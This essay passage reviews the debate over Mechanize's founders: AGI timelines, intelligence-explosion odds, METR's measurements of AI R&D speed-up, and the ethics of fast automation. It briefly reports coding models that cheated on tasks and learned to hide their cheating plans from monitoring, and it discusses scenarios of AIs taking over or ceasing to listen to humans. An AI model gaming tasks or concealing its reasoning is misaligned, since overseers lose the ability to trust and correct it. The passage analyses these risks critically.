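Patel then asked how likely a software-only explosion would be if AGI arrived in 2027. "Quite high," said Besiroglu, because AGI that early would mean that most of the progress had come from software. Mowshowitz concludes that the disagreement about the explosion mostly follows from the disagreement about dates. If AI needs much more hardware to match people, it will do so later and then improve more slowly.

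### How the predictions have done

Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, returned to the podcast in November 2026. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's new forecasts, including one for video games, a topic both sides had discussed in 2025.

| Prediction in spring 2025 | Who made it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can book a flight by the end of 2025 | Erdil; Mowshowitz thought the better agents basically could already | Unresolved, since neither set a test |
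| The solution to agency will look fairly simple in three to five years | Besiroglu, loosely; Mowshowitz thought it mostly solved | Not due until 2028 to 2030 |
| AI can play a newly released game it has never seen | Mowshowitz: not far off for turn-based games; Besiroglu: would change his mind substantially | Unresolved; Erdil expects AI to beat any game on Steam, the main PC game store, by 2027 |
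| OpenAI reaches $100 billion in revenue | Besiroglu, about 40 percent | Unresolved, and he gave no date |
| AI can do the first four parts of a travel agent's job by the end of 2026 | Mowshowitz | Unresolved, and partly conditional on anyone caring |

Revenue is the best documented of these. In late 2023 Erdil thought AI labs might take ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion. By spring 2025 he considered this his most important mistake, and thought $100 billion plausible by 2028 or 2029. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI alone was growing three- to fourfold a year. If it took in the $12 billion Erdil expected for 2025 and keeps that pace, it will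 pass $100 billion in 2027.

### Evidence from late 2026

The founders were right that growth in compute would slow, though it hasn't slowed by much so far. Josh You and Isabel Juniewicz (2026) report in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. At the present rate, three more orders of magnitude would take about seven and a half years. The largest training run can grow faster than chip sales if a lab puts more of its chips into one model.

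Spending may become a limit sooner. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. If that spending kept quadrupling every year, it would reach $4 trillion, several percent of world output, in a little over three years.

Some evidence also supports Mowshowitz. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

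The founders' view of AI research has held up less well. In 2025 Erdil doubted that AI had sped it up much. From August to October 2026, the independent evaluator METR studied this inside Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

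Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wasn't surprised. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), the loop behind an intelligence explosion, less than a year away, and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. But Anthropic was still adding chips very quickly, so its progress can't show whether the loop would continue on fixed hardware, which was Besiroglu's question.

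AI has progressed even faster in mathematics. In 2025 Erdil said that reasoning models hadn't produced a single interesting recombination of ideas, despite knowing more than any person. That part of his argument is out of date. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes hundreds of important results since then, including a solution, found in 88 hours, to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Erdil had also said that models don't invent interesting new concepts, and there is less evidence that they now do. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics.

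Patel thinks this gap matters less in AI research, where a lab mainly wants to know whether a change improves the model and can often test that. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Moravec's paradox predicts fast progress in maths, so this progress doesn't show that AI will soon be able to do ordinary office work. Even after changing his mind, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says it is "totally wrong" to think current models can automate all white-collar work. But that gap matters less if AI can do AI research without the common sense most jobs need, because it may be able to acquire the missing skills afterwards. Mechanize's founders had argued that research needs those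 ordinary skills too.

Other researchers disagree on this. 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese article on an earlier Patel episode, that OpenAI co-founder John Schulman expected AI to pass top experts at all computer work in three to four years. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, was asked what the most likely reason would be if no intelligence explosion had happened by 2036. His answer, close to Moravec's, was that AI might excel on every benchmark and still fail to cope with the real world.

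Erdil's own dates have come closer, but they don't all measure the same thing:

| When he gave it | What the date measures | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI that could do any job that can be done remotely | 40 years, or about 2063 |
| Spring 2025, with Barnett | The same | 30 years, or about 2055 |
| Spring 2025, with Barnett | Economic growth above 5 percent for a couple of years | 35 years, or about 2060 |
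| April 2025, with Patel | AI that can do literally everything remotely | 2045 |
| November 2026, with Patel | "Full automation" | 2040 |

Erdil's two 2025 forecasts for remote work are ten years apart, although he answered almost identical questions at about the same time. A five-year shift since then is therefore weak evidence that he changed his mind. Patel's summary doesn't define "full automation". If it includes physical work, Erdil now expects this harder milestone sooner than he once expected the automation of remote work, which would be a large change.

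Erdil also put the chance of a software-only explosion at 10 to 20 percent over the next three years. Patel summarized this as a roughly 20 percent chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029. In 2025 Patel had introduced both founders as people who didn't think an explosion was plausible, but Erdil gave no number then for comparison. Kokotajlo, his opponent in the November discussion, puts the chance of an explosion above 50 percent. Erdil says they differ because he sees too little evidence that better software can keep improving itself through many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips.

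Erdil expects that in 2027 robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI will be able to beat any game on Steam. Besiroglu said in 2025 that an AI finishing an unfamiliar new game would be a substantial reason to think he was wrong about how much AI still lacked.

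## Was it right to found Mechanize?

Whether it is right to speed up automation depends partly on whether superintelligence is three years away or twenty, but the founders' moral case doesn't rest only on timelines. A little over two hours into the interview, Patel asked why they thought it was good to automate labour as fast as possible when so many people think it's a bad idea.

### The founders' case

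Erdil answered that growth would make people much richer and bring products, including medical ones, that nobody can yet imagine. He expects the change to be bigger than the one between 1800 and today. Wages would probably rise at first, because AI would do part of a person's job and make the rest more valuable. Later they would fall, since employers won't pay a person much more than an AI costs for the same work. He thinks that by then people will own enormous amounts of capital, and even those who own none will be much better off than now.

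Besiroglu put the cost of each year of delay at perhaps tens of trillions of dollars of consumption. Erdil said a year's delay might mean that 100 million people alive today end up dying, and possibly 200 million. At $10 million per life, a high figure sometimes used in Western countries, 100 million lives are worth $1,000 trillion, roughly ten times the world's yearly output. Even his lower number looks too high, because only about 60 million people a year now die from all causes.

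People can oppose speeding up AI without giving great weight to the distant future, though Erdil concluded otherwise. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a 1.25 percent chance of everyone dying equals 100 million expected deaths. If getting AI a year earlier would save 100 million lives but raise the chance of everyone dying by more than 1.25 percentage points, the expected deaths would exceed the lives saved, even if future generations count for nothing. So Erdil's argument depends on whether speed adds to the danger.

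The founders said the answer was unclear. Erdil argued that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want, requires studying large models. He thought researchers limited to the computers of 2016 would have found nothing that later proved useful, and he expected a pause in 2025 to be just as unproductive. In his view, going faster made no clear difference to safety, so people might as well have cures from AI a year earlier. This is a decent argument against a long pause with no new hardware, but a weaker one for hurrying, because a slower pace would give researchers more time with each new model.

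The founders also doubt that anyone can steer the distant future. Besiroglu, borrowing a question from the economist Robin Hanson, asked what someone in the 1500s could have done that would predictably improve the world today. As an example of failed foresight, Erdil said that before the Second World War, the British government expected more casualties from bombing in the first few weeks than Britain went on to suffer in six years.

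Patel cited the British abolitionists as people who did change the long run. Erdil thought slavery ended mainly because industrialisation made it inefficient, and pointed out that Russia abolished serfdom in the 1860s without British pressure. Patel's better reply was that people only need to influence a crucial period that is coming soon, not a world a thousand years away. Erdil agreed that people have more influence now than in the past but thought it was still small. He does favour trying to give current AI systems good values and building better institutions.

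### Mowshowitz's verdict

Mowshowitz has no objection to AI that does useful work and makes life better. If superintelligence is far off, he thinks speeding up the automation of ordinary jobs could make sense. If it is close, he thinks the same work would bring it closer, leave less time to prepare and make a good outcome less likely. Mechanize would then have to be very careful to choose tasks that help with everyday work without also helping to build superintelligence.

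Mowshowitz calls this kind of training data "dual use", a term more often applied to technology with both civilian and military uses. An environment that trains a model to finish long projects at an insurance company may also train it to finish them in AI research. He adds that more varied training data could make models more intelligent in general.

Mowshowitz says he no longer worries about companies drawing more money into AI, once a common complaint among people who fear the technology. He now cares about which abilities a company works on. He doesn't explain the change, but by 2025 the big AI companies were raising so much money that one startup's investors made little difference.

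Among the reactions Mowshowitz collected, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, partly defended Mechanize. He prefers specialised AI to general superintelligence and thought the company was a step in the right direction. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that its product was one of the least specialised he had ever heard an AI company pitch, and pointed to the broad workplace skills listed in the launch announcement. Mechanize was also working directly on autonomy, which Ngo expected to be the last part of AGI to arrive.

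Ngo was right about the announcement. The actual business has been narrower: Mechanize has mainly sold coding environments to AI labs, and part of its team has now moved to Google. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's defence still fails, because AI researchers depend heavily on coding. Accounting environments would have fitted the founders' bet on ordinary labour much better.

Others objected to the goal itself. Jan Kulveit, a researcher who studies gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over people's roles, thought the founders had no sensible answer to that problem. He compared their approach to building superintelligence as soon as possible with no plan for alignment. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risks, respected the founders' earlier work. But he expected automation to be a huge loss for most people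 and thought it inseparable from runaway AI. He also noted that many of the world's biggest companies were already pursuing the same goal. That competition equally limits the harm Mechanize can do and the number of lives it can save.

Kulveit also thought that Mechanize's environments would make raw intelligence more valuable and so give labs more reason to race. The founders worry less about races, at least between countries. Erdil doubted that a one-year lead in AI would be enough for a country to risk war, since even Russia's missiles from 1970 or 1980 might deter an attacker today. Mowshowitz thinks this is a crazy view for people who predict 30 percent annual growth. At that rate, a one-year lead equals almost nine years of growth at today's pace, which is large but still much smaller than the gaps in Erdil's examples.

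### Trade, property and takeover

Erdil accepts that AIs will eventually do most of the work in the economy and could probably take over if they all decided to, but he doesn't think they would have much reason to. The United States could invade Guatemala, he said, but has little to gain by it. AIs will have developed inside an economy whose rules help everyone coordinate, he argues, and breaking those rules has downsides. If they already receive almost all the income, taking the rest would add little.

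Besiroglu added that, according to research on the causes of war, conflicting aims aren't enough to start one. Two sides can usually do better by negotiating, unless something else goes wrong, such as one side misjudging the other's strength.

Patel replied that the East India Company could have kept trading with India's rulers but conquered them instead. Erdil doubted that AIs would act as one group, since the young people in an economy don't. Patel thought AIs would coordinate more easily with each other than with people, because many would be copies of the same model. A negotiated settlement can still be a takeover. Giving in to Britain in the Opium Wars may have been better for China than fighting on, but it was worse than never having met the British. Besiroglu thought a peaceful transfer of power was much less worrying, because people could benefit from belonging to a vastly larger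 economy.

Mowshowitz asks why AIs that controlled the economy wouldn't take what was left, or why they would maintain the public goods that people need to survive. Erdil answers that the gain would be small. But even a small gain is worth taking if it outweighs the effort and risk, and both would fall as people lost the power to resist. Mowshowitz also doubts that people could live on their capital. He argues that property rights have never been secure over the long term, and would be even less secure for owners as outmatched as humans would be.

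Barnett has conceded part of this. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) quotes an article from earlier that year in which Barnett estimated about a one-in-three chance that wages fall below the cost of staying alive within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. In that article, he defined AGI as technology that can replace people in all work, including physical work. An economy can keep adding AI workers but can't add land, so eventually each extra worker produces less and wages fall. Barnett also wrote that people might lose their wealth to expropriation or violent revolution, in which case AGI could well be bad for them.

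This is in some tension with Erdil's comparison to Guatemala. If land and energy become the scarce resources, whatever people still own of them will be worth a lot to AIs.

Mechanize later argued that wealth from automation would spread widely because governments already redistribute so much. It noted that progressive taxes and welfare survive in most rich countries, even though the rich would gain from abolishing them, and gave Qatar as an example of how things might go. Drago answers that many other oil states treat their people badly because they don't need their labour. He says the exceptions tend to be places where citizens can credibly challenge the state, and automated repression would remove that ability. His objection is strong because most of the governments that now redistribute income depend on their citizens as workers, taxpayers and often voters. Their record is therefore weak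 evidence about how governments would act if they no longer needed people's work.

### "More than some evidence"

Erdil's biggest reason for doubting a takeover was the character of the AIs. He asked Patel to look at current models and imagine them doing such a thing. He saw no evidence that AI would become misaligned once it was superintelligent, as many people expect. When Patel granted that there was "some evidence that they're good boys", Erdil said there was "more than some evidence".

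Patel mentioned an OpenAI paper in which models doing coding tasks wrote in their reasoning that they would cheat. Erdil compared them to pupils who get a test with the answer key on the back. His comparison doesn't account for another of the paper's results. When the researchers penalised a model for planning to cheat in its written reasoning, it learned to hide the plan and still often cheated. So a model can look better behaved after training even when it isn't.

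Mowshowitz was appalled and asked whether Erdil had seen how o3 behaved. He wrote, "That's not how any of this works", but didn't explain why. The usual explanation is that a weak model has little to gain by defying people, whatever its goals, so its good behaviour doesn't show what a much stronger model would do. This is a serious problem for Erdil's argument, but it also means that hardly any amount of good behaviour would be reassuring, and Erdil could fairly ask what evidence would be.

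### The charge of betrayal

Dyos reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor". He could only be a traitor if he had been on her side. Mowshowitz makes a similar assumption when he calls Epoch AI an "AI Safety organization".

Epoch AI said on its website that it studied the forces behind AI and forecast the effects on the economy and society. That description does not commit it to making AI safer or slowing it down. Still, the confusion is understandable, because Jaime Sevilla, who leads Epoch AI, wrote during the dispute that he had helped start it to get more evidence on AI and its risks. He had since become more sceptical of those risks, and said that his staff held a range of views.

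Ngo had initially described the founders as part of the AI safety community. He complained that its members were good at identifying powerful ways to influence AI, such as tests for the most worrying abilities, and that someone else always then used them. In December 2024 he had warned that publishing tests of how well AI can do AI research might help labs automate that research.

Besiroglu told Ngo that the three founders had not been part of that community. Ngo passed this on, but thought they had benefited enough from the community for his criticism to still apply. Tao Lin, who had talked to all three over several years, sided with Besiroglu. Lin wrote that they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to acceleration or especially in favour of safety. Lin didn't feel betrayed. Barnett had also written publicly in 2023 that a peaceful AI takeover would be good.

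Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed and said "they clearly communicated safety priorities online", citing a statement that AI risks were worth investigating and preparing for. But the statement came from Sevilla, Epoch AI's leader, who didn't found Mechanize or leave to join it. The statement might matter to someone who supported Epoch AI because of his views, but it doesn't show that Besiroglu, Erdil or Barnett misled anyone.

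The writer Ben Landau-Taylor joked that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, was really funding startups. Open Philanthropy funded Epoch AI, but there is no evidence that it financed Mechanize, whose announced investors were all individuals.

### "The future of AI is already written"

In October 2025 the founders added the defence that full automation will happen whatever anyone does. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley and argue that any barriers people put in its way only delay it.

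Their first argument is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Isolated societies also develop in similar ways. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, street grids and professional armies.

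The founders then consider technologies that people have held back. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do much the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Human cloning is the hardest case for their argument, but they say it would take decades to bring a real advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. AI would bring large advantages quickly, so they think any country that refuses it will fall far behind.

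They also don't think AI will remain a tool that helps human workers. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without anyone there.

Drago calls this "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. He replies that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, and that the Romans made a concrete nobody could reproduce for nearly two thousand years. He also points to renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. And he asks why Mechanize needs to persuade engineers to help if automation is inevitable. Drago has a stake in the alternative, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI systems that each work for one person.

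His examples show that people can change when a technology arrives and which version comes first, but not that a competitive world could do without full automation forever. Drago says he can't guarantee that his approach will work. But Barnett and colleagues concede that delay is possible, which matters more to the moral question than whether full automation is inevitable. If it is inevitable, Mechanize can affect only how soon it arrives, and the founders still have to show that sooner is better. They spend one short section on this, mostly about longer lives, less suffering and greater joy. Even their cloning example suggests that the world can delay a powerful technology for a generation, which is about as long as many people who want to slow AI down are asking for.

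Kulveit objected that the founders left out the possibility that humanity will get better at making decisions together. He called their essay an example of smart people finding clever justifications for doing evil. Another critic doubted this, because the founders seemed to have held similar views well before they started the company. Kulveit also complained that they didn't explain what people would do in a fully automated economy.

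Barnett responded that he objects to AIs seizing power by force, but thinks it would probably be good, or at least neutral, if people willingly handed power to them through legal and economic processes. He hopes Mechanize will help bring that about. He thinks people could live on investments, welfare, charity, help from relatives and the few jobs, perhaps childcare, in which customers prefer a human.

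In 2023 Barnett described how such a handover could go wrong. In his scenario, AI takes over nearly all economic output within one to ten years, people keep their titles but give up real power, and the AIs slowly drift in their values until they stop listening to humans. He called this somewhat likely and very bad, and in 2025 he said it was still his best guess at how AI could go wrong. He thinks a violent outcome is unlikely and that a pause wouldn't make it much less likely. Even if a pause did help, he would accept the risk, because he believes faster AI could save billions of lives.
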